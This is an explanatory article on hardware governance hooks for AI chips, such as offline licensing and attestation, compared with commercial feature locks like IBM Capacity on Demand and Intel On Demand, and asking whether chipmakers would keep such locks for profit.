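# Would Chipmakers Keep Remote Control of AI Chips Because It Makes Money?

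## How AI chip controls and paid feature locks share the same machinery

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind large AI models. Most of the leading ones are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a frontier developer that uses more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for training. Because developers need so many chips, a government can gain some control over advanced AI by controlling who gets them, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Smugglers have evaded these restrictions. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Tim Fist and two co-authors at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank,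 describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips from a reseller. To deceive inspectors, the smuggler first set the chips up in a Malaysian data center, and only then sent them on to China.

Some researchers would put part of the enforcement inside the chip, so that a smuggled or misused chip slows down or stops. A *governance hook* is any part of a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) or its support services that lets a government or regulator check or restrict the chip's use. Hardware companies already install something similar for their own purposes. A *feature lock* is a technical block on a function that the buyer's hardware can already perform, which the seller removes for payment or by permission. Makers of mainframes, server processors, cars and printers have all shipped products with feature locks.

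This similarity could affect how long chip controls last. If a government requires governance hooks in AI chips, and some years later the danger passes or the law lapses, would chipmakers remove the hooks or keep them because they had found a way to make money from them?

### How a device accepts a license

Modern locks of this kind mostly use public-key cryptography. The maker generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. The maker uses the private key to create a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message, but cannot forge one. At the factory, the maker puts the public key into the device, along with a little permanent code that uses it. Together they form the *root of trust*, which determines which firmware and licenses the device accepts.

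A chipmaker can sell an extra function that is already on the chip but locked. When the chip powers on, the root of trust checks that the firmware carries the maker's signature, a procedure called secure boot. A counter that can only go up records the oldest firmware version the chip may run, so the owner cannot go back to one from before the lock existed. To unlock the function, the buyer pays and sends in the chip's identity number. The maker writes a *license token*, a piece of data that specifies which functions the chip may run, and sometimes for how long, and signs it with the private key. The buyer loads the token. The firmware checks the signature against the stored public key, compares the identity number with its own, and makes sure nobody has used the token before. If everything matches, it changes the settings that held the function back. The seller may later want proof of what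 the chip is running. The chip can provide this through *attestation*, a signed report on its identity, firmware or settings that an outsider can check.

Sellers can issue one-time or recurring licenses. Once a chip accepts the token for a one-time license, the seller has nothing left to withhold. A recurring license expires on a set date or after a metered amount of work, and the owner then has to get another. Governance designs rely on recurring licenses because, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains, no one can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded, and cut off from the internet. A chip that stops working unless its license is renewed doesn't need that command.

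The check can happen inside the chip or on a server. With a local check, the token can arrive on a memory stick, and the chip never needs a network connection. A server check lets the seller monitor the device live and refuse service at once. The local check is more private, but if the license is recurring, the owner can operate independently of the seller only until the current allowance runs out. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents already in use, describes a slow online loop, in which someone decides whether to renew the license, and a fast loop inside the chip, which counts use and enforces the cap.

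The *key holder*, whoever controls the private key that signs firmware or licenses, decides what the device accepts. A chip can check a signature, but not whether the signer works in a ministry or a sales department. *Resourced Authority* locates governance authority in the signing key and suggests that a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders signing together could hold it. If the chipmaker holds the key instead, it can use the same circuit to charge for features.

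### The governance designs and their commercial parts

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers brought the idea to a policy audience in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Under their "operating license", a dedicated security module blocks a data-center chip from operating without valid firmware and, where the rules require one, a current license. The license key needs periodic renewal from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". *Secure, Governable Chips* compares this to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and says similar hardware licenses already exist in some commercial settings. The later CNAS paper cites two examples, Intel On Demand for server processors and IBM's Capacity on Demand.

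An operating license thus relies on a signed key, a firmware check and a remote report, as do products that companies have already sold. Aarne, Fist and Withers want to make these mechanisms harder to defeat, since commercial versions seldom have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. They estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to do this. They also note that the features, once mandatory, "need not be used immediately". That is sensible preparation for an emergency, but it also means the features could sit in working chips for years without any public use, giving the maker time to think of a private use for them.

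*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) details *offline licensing*, under which an AI chip does a set amount of work per license and then needs a new one. Each license contains the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's operations. The example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles per second.

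When the chip starts up or uses up its current license, it checks its memory for a new one. A valid license has the chip's own identity number, a license number higher than any the chip has used before, a reasonable allowance (not a negative one, for example), and a signature that matches the regulator's public key. The chip computes nothing until it finds one. It then records the license number so that nobody can use the license twice, adds the allowance to a meter, and counts the meter down as it works.

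None of this requires a new chip. A first version would need only firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and some memory that is hard to alter. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie guessed in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and that deployment might follow within a year. He thought it would probably be simpler to build than the limiter Nvidia introduced in 2021 to restrict cryptocurrency mining, because an offline license does not require detecting what kind of work the chip is doing.

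A company that wanted to rent out chip functions by the hour could use nearly all of this design unchanged, except for the regulator's key. That key sits awkwardly in firmware that the chip trusts because the maker signed it, so the regulator's key depends on the maker's. Petrie would rather chipmakers not decide who gets a license, because of conflicts of interest such as the bad publicity that follows a refusal, but he would let them distribute approved licenses from their existing servers. The maker would then run everything except the licensing decisions.

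If the regulator withdrew, the chipmaker could release firmware that either removes the license check or replaces the regulator's public key with the chipmaker's own. The second option would turn offline licensing into a subscription. Owners could not avoid this by keeping the old firmware, because it would still require licenses that no one was issuing.

Petrie's 2025 design would prevent a chipmaker without the private key from taking over the lock. It scatters thousands of small licensing circuits through the chip, each with the public key fixed in its wiring, where no update can change it. Each circuit generates a random number, an authorizer signs a license for that number alone, and the allowance resets to zero at every power-on. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100. Because no update could disable the lock, someone would have to keep signing licenses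 for as long as the chips ran, or publish the private key so that owners could sign their own.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, give more attention to the danger of rules that only ever tighten. They would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a separate secure processor, which accepts new rules only when a set number of parties from a larger group have signed them. Recurring licenses would state the oldest rule set a chip may still run, and the device would send nothing out without its owner's permission. As a safeguard, owners might keep a permanent right to return to a minimal rule set, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, though the chip would still contain a mechanism for controlling its use. The signed updates and recurring licenses have commercial equivalents, but the voting does not, since a seller has no reason to ask several governments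 before switching on a feature it has sold.

O'Gara and colleagues break offline licensing into a license, a meter and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. A paid feature lock that charges by use has all three, while one that charges once can do without the meter. O'Gara and colleagues name Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent, and Intel's documentation (2022) shows that the program includes license activation, usage counters for individual features and signed attestation. A meter could measure clock cycles, energy or the volume of data passing between chips, among other things, and modern GPUs already track many such quantities, so engineers would not have to invent many meters. The throttles would differ, because a seller typically withholds an extra feature while the rest of the processor works normally, whereas a regulator trying to stop a training run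 would want to withhold the computing itself.

Skeptics noticed the resemblance early. Rohlf (2024), a security specialist, called the governance proposals conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), which publishers use to stop people copying films and games. He worried that if every chip shared one software flaw, an adversary who found it could unlock all of them cheaply.

As of 2026, the governance versions are still mostly proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, classes licensing for regulatory reporting as deployable now and licensing enforced by the hardware itself as still needing research. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) places enforcement in general nearer to policy proposals than to designs an engineer could build. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, concerns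 checks on where chips are. There is no retired licensing scheme for AI chips to study, so most of the evidence about what makers do with such machinery has to come from locks they built for commercial reasons.

### The persistence argument

The *persistence argument* is the claim that profit would keep governance hooks in place after the need for them had ended. It has four premises, and it needs all of them:

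1. Governance and sales can use the same parts.
2. Once the parts are in the chips, makers find ways to charge through them.
3. The income outweighs the cost of keeping them.
4. What the makers keep, a government could still use for control.

Commercial products that combine signed licenses, device identities, meters and attestation support the premise that AI chip controls and paid feature locks share parts. The premise would be weaker if governance turned out to depend on things no seller would pay for. Possible examples include tamper-proof cases, thousands of redundant circuits and private keys divided among governments. The later CNAS paper notes that Nvidia has described "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope for the security of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Governments might fund stronger protection under a public mandate, but it is less clear that a chipmaker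 would keep maintaining it for the sake of sales.

A good test of the claim that makers find ways to charge is a feature that was added for some other reason and priced later. A lock designed for sale from the start can show that locks make money, but not that a security or compliance feature turns into a paid one. O'Gara and colleagues describe a commercial motive for monitoring how chips are used. Some customers have bought Nvidia's gaming chips in bulk for AI training, in breach of its terms of service, and a company that could monitor use could keep its cheaper products out of its more expensive market. The December CNAS paper includes a similar separation, on security grounds, in a list of illustrative options that it does not press for. A tamper-resistant limit on high-speed communication between gaming GPUs would set them apart from data-center chips, so that makers could export them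 freely. The same limit could also protect the more expensive market. However, a motive to charge doesn't show that makers do charge, and devices that have carried signed firmware and attestation for years while their makers charged nothing through them would count against the claim.

The third premise requires comparing the income from a feature lock with its costs, which outsiders can seldom do directly. The relevant income is *lock-dependent revenue*, the amount a seller would lose by removing the lock. It can be much smaller than the revenue that passes through the lock, because some customers would have paid a higher price for a chip with everything switched on. The costs are those of running license servers, guarding private keys, testing firmware and losing annoyed customers to rivals. If a maker keeps a lock despite complaints and competition, and no law requires it, the income probably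 exceeds the costs. Abandoning a working lock suggests the opposite, unless a court or regulator required it.

Income from market access is different from income from paid features. Petrie suggests that Nvidia and its competitors might adopt offline licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and the January CNAS report recommends that the Commerce Department offer chip firms commitments of roughly that kind. This could be a strong reason to install governance hooks, but it would disappear if the export rules ended. The argument that chipmakers would keep the hooks anyway therefore depends on income that would continue without those rules.

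As for the last premise, a lock can survive and still be useless to a government. One-time licenses leave nothing to revoke on chips that buyers have already unlocked. A lock on a side feature will not prevent anyone from training a model, and protection that deters a paying customer may not stop a state-backed smuggler for long. If the maker holds the only private key, the government also has to persuade or compel the maker to use it. The most direct support for the premise would be a case in which someone used a commercial lock to shut off a device's main function for a particular user, for reasons unrelated to payment.

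## IBM mainframes: capacity switched on by license

Mainframes are large computers that banks, insurers and governments use for work that must not stop, such as clearing payments. IBM dominates the market. Since 1999 it has sold mainframes containing processors that the customer has not paid for and cannot use until IBM supplies a license. The scheme is much older than Intel On Demand, and IBM still offers it.

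IBM announced Capacity Upgrade on Demand in January 1999 for the G5 generation of its S/390 mainframes. The larger G5 machines held 12 processors, up to ten of which could run customers' programs, according to IBM's *S/390 Parallel Enterprise Server and OS/390 Reference Guide* (1999). Prickett Morgan (1999) reported that going from two active processors to three, or from eight to ten, now took only a firmware change, but that going from five to ten could still mean new hardware and "a weekend of hell". ESJ's *Inside IBM* (1999) gave the second quarter of that year as the feature's expected release, while IBM promised in its guide that customers could upgrade without a shutdown from the third quarter.

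In the 1999 guide, IBM also offered backup processors for emergencies, which it could switch on over a data link at the customer's request instead of sending an engineer. For more than 25 years, therefore, IBM has been able to remotely change what an installed mainframe can do, although this service only added capacity.

Short-term rental, called On/Off Capacity on Demand, came with the z990 mainframe. Planet Mainframe (2003) gave September 15, 2003 as the date when z/VM, one of IBM's operating systems, would support it on the z990. IBM extended the offering to more types of processor in May and June 2004, according to its *zSeries 990 and 890 Update* (2005). The current generation, the z17, works the same way. The Stack reported that when IBM launched the z17 in April 2025, it presented Capacity on Demand as an answer to "cloud elasticity requirements". The *IBM z17 ME2 and IBM z17 MER Technical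 Guide* (Palacio, Ashida and colleagues, 2026) describes two further z17 models and includes a chapter on system upgrades and an appendix on pricing by use.

### How licensed code limits the machine

The main z17 model comes in sizes with 43, 90, 136, 183 or 208 processors available to the customer, who can buy the use of far fewer. IBM's guide to an older mainframe, the z13s, says that the firmware, called Licensed Internal Code, loads when the machine starts and gives each processor its function. Processors without a function are spares. Any spare can take on any function while the machine is running, so the spares also help keep the machine available.

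A configuration record sets how much capacity the code may activate. IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) calls this an LICCC (Licensed Internal Code Configuration Control) record, and it serves as a license token. Installing a new record can turn on processors already in the machine without adding hardware or interrupting the server. A record can't activate processors that aren't installed, so a customer who expects to grow has to order a large enough machine at the start.

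The code controls how fast the processors run as well as how many are active. IBM describes a mainframe's general-purpose capacity with a three-digit code. The first digit gives the speed, and the other two give the number of active processors. A 611 and a 711 both have eleven active processors, but the 711 runs them at full speed. In one of IBM's examples, a z17 set to 701 has a rating of 278 million service units (MSUs), the measure of capacity that IBM uses in software pricing, and the same machine set to 710 has a rating of 2,253.

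Customers can order a record on Resource Link, an IBM website. They download it to the Support Element, a computer that controls the mainframe, then install and activate it there. After a permanent upgrade, the mainframe sends IBM a report of its new configuration within 24 hours. IBM does not treat the installation as complete, or accept the next permanent order online, until it has processed that report. IBM also uses such reports to calculate charges for temporary capacity, relying on them roughly as a regulator would rely on attestation.

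### What customers can buy, and when it runs out

A permanent upgrade adds processors, speed or memory with no expiry date. IBM charges one fee per record, and billing starts when the customer downloads it. A customer can also buy capacity and leave it switched off, or switch off capacity it already owns. Keeping capacity off can save money because the price of some software licenses depends on the server's total active capacity.

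On/Off Capacity on Demand is a rental that lets a customer activate up to twice the general-purpose capacity it owns, and up to twice its number of processors of each special type, if the hardware is present. Customers use it for seasonal peaks, end-of-period accounts and testing, and can set rules for the operating system to turn the capacity on automatically. A postpaid record is free to install, and IBM bills the following month for each 24-hour period of use, plus software and maintenance charges. With a prepaid record, the customer buys tokens, each of which covers one MSU or one special-purpose processor for one day. The machine deducts tokens as it uses the capacity, much as a chip under Petrie's offline licensing would count down clock cycles.

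An On/Off record lasts 180 days by default. IBM can renew it automatically if the machine is connected to IBM's remote support service. Otherwise, the capacity switches off at midnight Greenwich time on the expiry date unless the customer orders a renewal. IBM doesn't charge for hardware when a customer uses an ordinary On/Off record to turn back on capacity it already owns.

Capacity Backup is for a company that needs extra processors only in an emergency, such as when a fire destroys one of its two data centers and the other must take over. The company buys a backup record for one to five years and pays one hardware fee when it downloads the record. In an emergency it can run the extra processors for up to 90 days, after which they switch off and the company must buy a replenishment before it can use the record again. It also gets one free ten-day test for each year of the contract. IBM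 does not charge more for its software during the emergency, because the backup replaces capacity that the customer has lost elsewhere. IBM (2012) already divided its catalog into "replacement capacity," which brought no extra IBM software charges, and "billable capacity," which did.

Since the previous generation, the z16, IBM has also sold a way to move capacity between sites for up to a year at a time. The terms resemble some that a chip regulator might write. A customer may shift capacity only within one country, may make at most 12 adjustments per machine in 12 months, and must finish each shift within 24 hours. IBM requires monitoring of every machine in the scheme, and those without an automatic connection to IBM must have their configuration data uploaded each month. But the country rule is a term of sale, and IBM's guide does not describe a check that would catch someone who had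 secretly moved the hardware.

The licensed code also controls what kind of work a processor may do. IBM sells *specialty engines*, which are ordinary mainframe processors assigned to a narrower job. One type runs Linux, another helps several mainframes share data, and others take over database work or manage input and output. A customer can buy them permanently for a one-time fee, rent them by the day, or include them in a backup record. They expire with the record that activated them. A customer can also convert a Linux processor into another type, or turn some specialty engines into general-purpose processors, through a sales representative and without replacing hardware.

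The machine sends daily warnings during the last five days of a temporary record, then returns to its permanent configuration when the record expires. The customer loses the extra capacity but keeps the computer it bought. A government that took over this scheme could put pressure on a user who depended on rented processors, but expiry alone would not stop the machine.

### Why it can pay to sell disabled hardware

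A company that makes a working processor and then disables it has spent money on something it isn't selling, at least for now. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, argue that manufacturers may intentionally damage some of their products to charge different customers different prices. They add that this may be a Pareto improvement, in which someone gains and nobody loses.

Suppose, for example, that twenty buyers each want one machine, which costs 10 to make whether or not the seller limits it. The buyers value the machines as follows.

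| Buyers | Value of a full machine | Value of a limited machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heavy users | 100 | 60 |
| Ten light users | 45 | 40 |

If the seller offers only one version at one price, it earns the most by selling the full machine at 100. Only the ten heavy users buy, and the profit is 10 × (100 − 10) = 900. At a price of 45, all twenty users would buy, but the profit would be only 20 × (45 − 10) = 700.

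Now suppose the seller also offers a limited machine at 40, the most that light users will pay. This machine is worth 60 to heavy users, so they would gain 20 by buying it. To keep them buying the full machine, the seller cuts its price to 80, which also gives them a gain of 20. (Assume that they choose the full machine when the two deals are equally good.) The profit is 10 × 70 from the heavy users plus 10 × 30 from the light users, or 1,000, which is 100 more than before. Heavy users pay 20 less each, and light users, who previously bought nothing, get a machine at a price equal to its value to them.

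This doesn't work for every product. The seller gave up 200 in discounts to heavy users to gain 300 from light users, and with other numbers it could have lost money. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out the exact condition. Let *v* be what a customer would pay for the full product, λ(*v*) what the same customer would pay for the limited one, and *c* the cost of making either. Selling both versions raises profit if

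(λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)

falls as *v* rises, near the price a monopolist would charge for the full product alone. The limit has to take away a larger share of the value, after costs, from the customers who value the product most. In the example, the ratio is 50/90, or about 0.56, for heavy users and 30/35, or about 0.86, for light users.

If the limited machine were instead worth 60% of the full one to everybody, light users would pay only 27 for it. The seller would have to cut the full machine's price to 67 to keep heavy users buying it, and would earn 740. The seller would earn more by selling only the full machine, at 100.

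A cap on active processors plausibly meets McAfee's condition. A company with a small workload has little use for twenty more processors, while a large bank could not do its work without them. Customers' workloads also grow, so a lock that the seller can later remove has an advantage over permanent damage. Suppose three of the light users come to value the machines as heavy users do. The full machine is now worth 40 more to them than the limited one they own, so the seller can charge 40 to unlock each machine. That adds 120 with no manufacturing cost and brings the total to 1,120. If the seller had to build replacement machines at 10 each, the three upgrades would add only 90.

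The lock is still a gamble on how demand will develop. A seller that had held out for 100 would have made 900 at first and another 270 when those three customers finally bought full machines, or 1,170 in total. With only two such customers, both strategies would have made 1,080. The later sales also depend on the light users going without a machine in the meantime instead of buying a competitor's.

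Once customers have the limited machines, a seller that removed the lock would give up the 120. It would also struggle to sell a full machine at 80, because the one at 40 could do the same work. Both losses count as part of the seller's lock-dependent revenue.

### Intel's 486SX

A cruder example is Intel's 486SX, released in 1991. It was a 486 processor with its floating-point unit, a circuit for calculating with fractional numbers, disabled. Tredennick (1991), writing in *Microprocessor Report*, called Intel's plan "blatantly avaricious" and listed three products made from essentially the same chip: the full 486DX at $588, the 486SX at $258, and the 487SX, a full-function upgrade for 486SX owners, at $799.

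OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* casts doubt on the common story that Intel made the 486SX just to use chips with faulty floating-point units. The 486DX began shipping in volume in late 1989, and manufacturing defects would have been worst in the first 18 months or so, before the 486SX existed. If the story were true, the 486SX would have been salvage, and the theory of damaged goods would not apply. A person who claimed to have worked on the 486 said that Intel disabled the units after production, using a mechanism built into the chip. That account is unconfirmed, but it fits the timing better.

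The upgrade used no license either. Buyers of the 487SX got another complete 486 with its pins arranged differently, and installing it shut off the chip they already had. The 486SX and its upgrade together cost $1,057, $469 more than buying a 486DX at the start. Tech Monitor reported columnist John Dvorak's view that Intel wanted to stop second-hand 486 chips from flooding the market when people upgraded. The web page that preserves Tredennick's complaint adds that the 486SX was "a big success", so buyers' anger did not make the lock unprofitable. But unlike IBM, which sends a record, Intel had to make a second processor for every upgrade.

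### Why IBM's scheme has lasted

McAfee's theory applies to a seller with market power. If limiting a product saves nothing, a competitive market will offer only the full version, because a rival can undercut the seller by leaving everything switched on. The theory fits IBM's present position well, but IBM faced competition when the scheme began. In January 1999 Hitachi Data Systems was preparing to announce its Skyline II mainframes, and Amdahl was another possible competitor. Prickett Morgan thought IBM had brought the new features forward from its next generation to keep customers from looking at Hitachi's machines. IBM was using locked capacity to compete, and customers could see upgrading without a shutdown as an improvement. Hitachi and Amdahl left the market for IBM-compatible mainframes soon afterward, which made the scheme easier to keep.

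Leaving IBM is also hard. In TechChannel's *Your z17 Upgrade Calculus*, the analyst Steven Dickens describes smaller customers with neglected machines whose last three technology chiefs all promised to abandon the mainframe. After 15 years, these companies have "not moved a single thing off". He gives no figures for how common they are, but a company that can't replace its mainframe in 15 years is unlikely to leave over the price of activating a few processors.

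Service contracts also tie customers to IBM, but more weakly. When a customer's maintenance agreement ends, the machine loses its connection to IBM's remote support. According to an IBM support page, the customer can then no longer order permanent upgrades or backup records on IBM's website, but can still order On/Off records there with a special feature. Losing these ordering options is mostly an inconvenience, because IBM's sales representatives also sell upgrades.

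IBM argues that customers want spare capacity but would rather not pay for all of it in advance. In its 1999 guide, IBM promised "at most minimal cost" for dormant processors, which made it cheaper to try a new application than to bring in another server. Backup records support IBM's argument best. Without them, a company preparing for a disaster would have to buy a second set of active processors that it might never use. Some customers would therefore want the lock's services even if they had a choice of suppliers, which distinguishes it from locks that owners only resent.

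How much IBM earns from the lock is less clear. TechChannel reports that mainframe revenue rose 67% after the z17's release, but that figure covers whole machines. Dickens also attributes about half of the strong sales to the timing of customers' leases.

Customers still have reasons to complain. Under one of its older software licensing plans, IBM charges for the highest capacity the customer enabled during the month, whether or not the customer used it. Other companies' software may need new license keys, or cost more, when capacity rises. Combining upgrades can also raise capacity unexpectedly. In one of IBM's examples, a customer installs a permanent upgrade while temporary processors are running at a lower speed. The temporary processors speed up to match, total capacity rises by 47%, and the customer may owe more than it intended. IBM advises switching off or adjusting the temporary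 capacity first. Owners who sell a machine must also delete its on-demand records before handing it over.

Another problem is that IBM eventually stops selling the licenses. It withdrew the z14 from sale on June 30, 2021, but allowed upgrades made only through code until June 29, 2022 (Palacio, Lascu and White, *IBM Z Functional Matrix*, 2022). IBM stopped selling hardware for the z16 at the end of 2025, and owners cannot turn on additional capacity after December 31, 2026. The same deadline for the z15 has already passed. In TechChannel, Rick Schoonmaker, who directs product management for IBM's mainframes, advises customers to get all the capacity they will need until their next upgrade before the deadline. He also argues that customers who upgrade every generation or every other one don't have to buy a whole new machine each time.

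A maker can profit from keeping processors locked even after it stops selling unlocks. After the deadline, any processors the owner never bought stay locked inside a working computer, and IBM can no longer collect fees for unlocking them. But IBM still has a commercial reason to keep them locked, because an owner who needs more capacity now has to consider a newer mainframe.

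## Intel: selling processor features after the sale

IBM sells its locked capacity to customers who find it hard to leave. Intel has twice tried to sell unlocks to buyers with more choice, first for home computers and later for servers. It closed the first program and appears to have dropped the second.

### The Upgrade Service

In 2010 Best Buy, an American electronics chain, stocked a $50 upgrade card for a Gateway desktop computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Charging $50 to Unlock CPU's Full Features*, a code on the card would switch on Hyper-Threading, which lets each processor core work on two tasks at once, and some extra cache, a small store of fast memory. The computer's Pentium G6951 chip already had both. TechPowerUp reported that 1 MB of the chip's 4 MB cache was locked. According to eWeek, owners ran an installer, typed in the code and restarted the computer, while Intel's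 server checked that the code was genuine. Intel said it wanted people to be able to upgrade a PC without hiring a professional.

The $50 card added about half the price of the $99 processor, and WikiChip's *Intel Upgrade Service* cites a reviewer's point that buying a better Core i3 chip in the first place cost only $15 more. The card therefore made sense mainly for someone who already owned the computer and had not expected to need more performance. A year later Intel offered the same $50 deal for three more low-end chips. Engadget's *The Intel Upgrade Service* described the offer as "Once again charging you $50 to do stuff your CPU already does". Intel closed the service by the end of 2011, for reasons that are unclear.

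### How Intel On Demand unlocks a feature

Intel's second attempt was for Xeon processors, its line for servers. Intel first called it Software Defined Silicon and renamed it Intel On Demand in November 2022. Outsiders can follow the mechanism closely because many servers run Linux, whose source code is public, and Intel had to add a driver to it. A driver is the program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. David Box of Intel wrote this one, and Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, sets out its main functions. Together with the documentation of the Linux kernel (2022), the core of the operating system, it gives this sequence:

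1. The server's operator writes an *Authentication Key Certificate* into permanent memory inside the processor. The processor will use this key to check licenses.
2. The operator loads a *Capability Activation Payload*, which is On Demand's license token, for the feature the customer has bought.
3. The processor checks the payload against the key certificate. If the payload is genuine, the processor changes its own configuration.
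4. The operator switches the server fully off and on again, a cold reboot, and the feature becomes available.

The Upgrade Service required Intel's server to approve each code. On Demand moved the check into the chip, so a processor could accept a license without an internet connection, as an AI chip would under offline licensing.

According to the layout Intel published, each license contains a type (one-time or metered), a 64-bit license number, codes for the features it unlocks, and the Protected Processor Inventory Number of the one processor it is for. The inventory number's name suggests that servers used it to track stock before anyone based licenses on it. If so, it is a small example of a part that became commercially useful later.

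The licenses have no field for an expiry date, and the commands that Intel documented do not include one for withdrawing a license. However, Intel wrote that a license could "potentially migrate from one CPU to another", which would require the first processor to give it up. Each license also has a bit that marks it as valid, so Intel may have planned a way to clear that bit.

Intel's arrangement of license keys is more useful to a regulator. The processor stores a fingerprint of the license key, and Intel's documentation attributes that key to the "OEM", the company that builds the server. This suggests that a server maker could sign licenses itself, while Intel's root of trust determined which server makers the processor would accept. If so, Intel had already built a chip that accepts a licensing authority other than the chipmaker, and that authority is set after the chip leaves the factory.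 A government agency could in principle take the server maker's place. It would still depend on Intel's firmware, just as the regulator in Petrie's 2024 design depends on the chipmaker's.

Other details show that Intel designed the lock for occasional sales. The processor counts failed attempts to load a key or a license, and it limits how many times anyone can load one before the next power cycle. It also warns when it has used 50%, 75% and 90% of the updates its license memory allows. A customer who buys two or three features may never see those warnings. A chip that needed a new license every six days, as in Petrie's example, would write to that memory about 60 times a year. An engineer adapting On Demand for recurring licenses would have to check that the memory could handle that many updates.

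### Counting use and proving it

A server operator can request two reports from the processor. The *state certificate* lists the licenses on the chip. The *meter certificate*, meant for customers who pay by use, shows how much they have used the features.

The meter certificate contains the processor's number, a master counter that tracks how long the processor has had power, and one counter for each licensed feature. By default, a counter goes up by one every second. If the master counter rises by 86,400 between two readings and a feature's counter rises by 21,600, the processor was on for 24 hours and the provider can bill for six hours of the feature. According to the driver's Linux kernel change log, the processor updates the certificate only every eight hours. In April 2024 Box added a way to read the current count between updates, but without the same assurance that the count is authentic.

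Customers control their own servers, so a company billing by use cannot trust a file from the customer without checking it. Intel used attestation through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets devices prove what they are. The server's security hardware and the On Demand circuit first negotiate a protocol version and a set of algorithms. The security hardware then requests the circuit's certificate and sends the circuit a challenge. If the circuit passes, the security hardware can request signed fingerprints of the memory holding the state and meter certificates. If a customer edited the usage figures, the file would no longer match the signed fingerprint.

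Intel's meter records usage for billing. Unlike the meter in offline licensing, it has no documented allowance that could run out, so a provider with an unpaid bill would have to rely on its contract with the customer.

### What Intel sold

Intel still had a web page for On Demand in March 2025. The page covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and listed a security upgrade, a "Communications and Storage Suite" and, on the fifth generation, a tool for managing disks. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* gives an overlapping list, and together the two lists contain six products.

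| Product | What it does |
|---|---|
| Software Guard Extensions (SGX) | Keeps a program's data in protected memory that the operating system cannot read |
| QuickAssist Technology | Compresses and encrypts data |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Spreads work, such as network traffic, among processor cores |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Copies and moves data in memory |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database searches and analysis |
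| Virtual RAID on CPU | Combines several drives, for example so that data survives the failure of one |

Customers could pay in two ways. Under the *activation model*, they bought a feature once, either when the server was built or later as an upgrade. Under the *consumption model*, they paid for use, through a company that supplied the server as a service. Of the six providers listed on Intel's page, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and phoenixNAP offered the consumption model; Supermicro, Montage Technology and Variscale offered the activation model; and Lenovo offered both.

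All six products help with particular jobs, and a server still works without them. A growing business will eventually need more of IBM's locked processors, but a Xeon owner who needs to compress more data can either buy QuickAssist or let the ordinary cores do it more slowly. A government that controlled On Demand could therefore make some servers less efficient, but could not stop a training run with it.

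### From the first patches to an archived repository

Box (2021), in *Documentation*, proposed the driver to Linux developers on September 24, 2021. They accepted a later version in February 2022, and it came out with Linux 5.18. Intel gave details of the service in November 2022. The next month, Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that Linux 6.2 would add support for metering, ahead of the first processors for which Intel planned to sell licenses.

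The driver gained its last new functions in April 2024. Some of that work prepared for commands that would send data to the processor and get data back in a single exchange, which is how attestation works. But as of the fourth release candidate of Linux 6.19, *Intel On Demand (Software Defined Silicon) driver* (Box, 2022) contains only the four older commands, which load keys and licenses and read the two certificates. Intel had designed and documented attestation for On Demand, but its Linux driver still couldn't request it. Later changes, up to June 2025, were housekeeping.

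On November 10, 2025, Intel archived the project's code repository on GitHub, making it read-only. Phoronix reported this and found that Intel had also removed most On Demand documents from its website, leaving some old PDFs. Tom's Hardware, relaying Phoronix's report, concluded that Intel had abandoned the program and would leave it out of its next server processors.

Intel seems to have made no announcement, so the case that On Demand ended rests on indirect signs. The archived GitHub repository is the weakest of them. Intel archived about two dozen other projects in the same months. A copy from before the archiving contains only documentation, although Tom's Hardware described the repository as the software On Demand needed. The driver and the tool for loading licenses are part of Linux itself, so archiving the repository doesn't affect them.

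The missing web pages are better evidence, since a company that wants to sell upgrades has to tell people what it sells. The newer processors are better evidence still, because nobody has reported On Demand working on Xeon 6, which followed the fifth generation. Intel may once have planned to offer it there. A 2022 entry in the driver's change log links to a draft description of the meter in a folder labelled "gnr-review", and GNR is a common abbreviation for Granite Rapids, part of the Xeon 6 family. If the label does refer to Granite Rapids, Intel decided against extending the lock to a generation for which it had already begun drafting documentation. Without new chips to unlock, the business would shrink as customers replaced their older servers.

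Intel has very likely stopped developing On Demand and offering it to new customers. It is less clear whether a company that already owns a fifth-generation Xeon can still buy an upgrade through a supplier such as Lenovo.

### What remains in the servers

Customers who bought a one-time license should keep their features even after Intel closes the sales program. The license is stored in the processor's own memory, the processor checks it without contacting Intel, and the published format gives it no end date. However, Intel does not appear to have promised this publicly, and a later firmware update could change how the check works.

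Replacing hardware is riskier because each license covers one numbered processor. If a processor fails, the company may need a new license for the replacement, and someone has to be willing to issue it. Customers who pay by use depend on their contracts. Their meters can keep counting after Intel loses interest, but the counts are of little use unless a provider still reads them.

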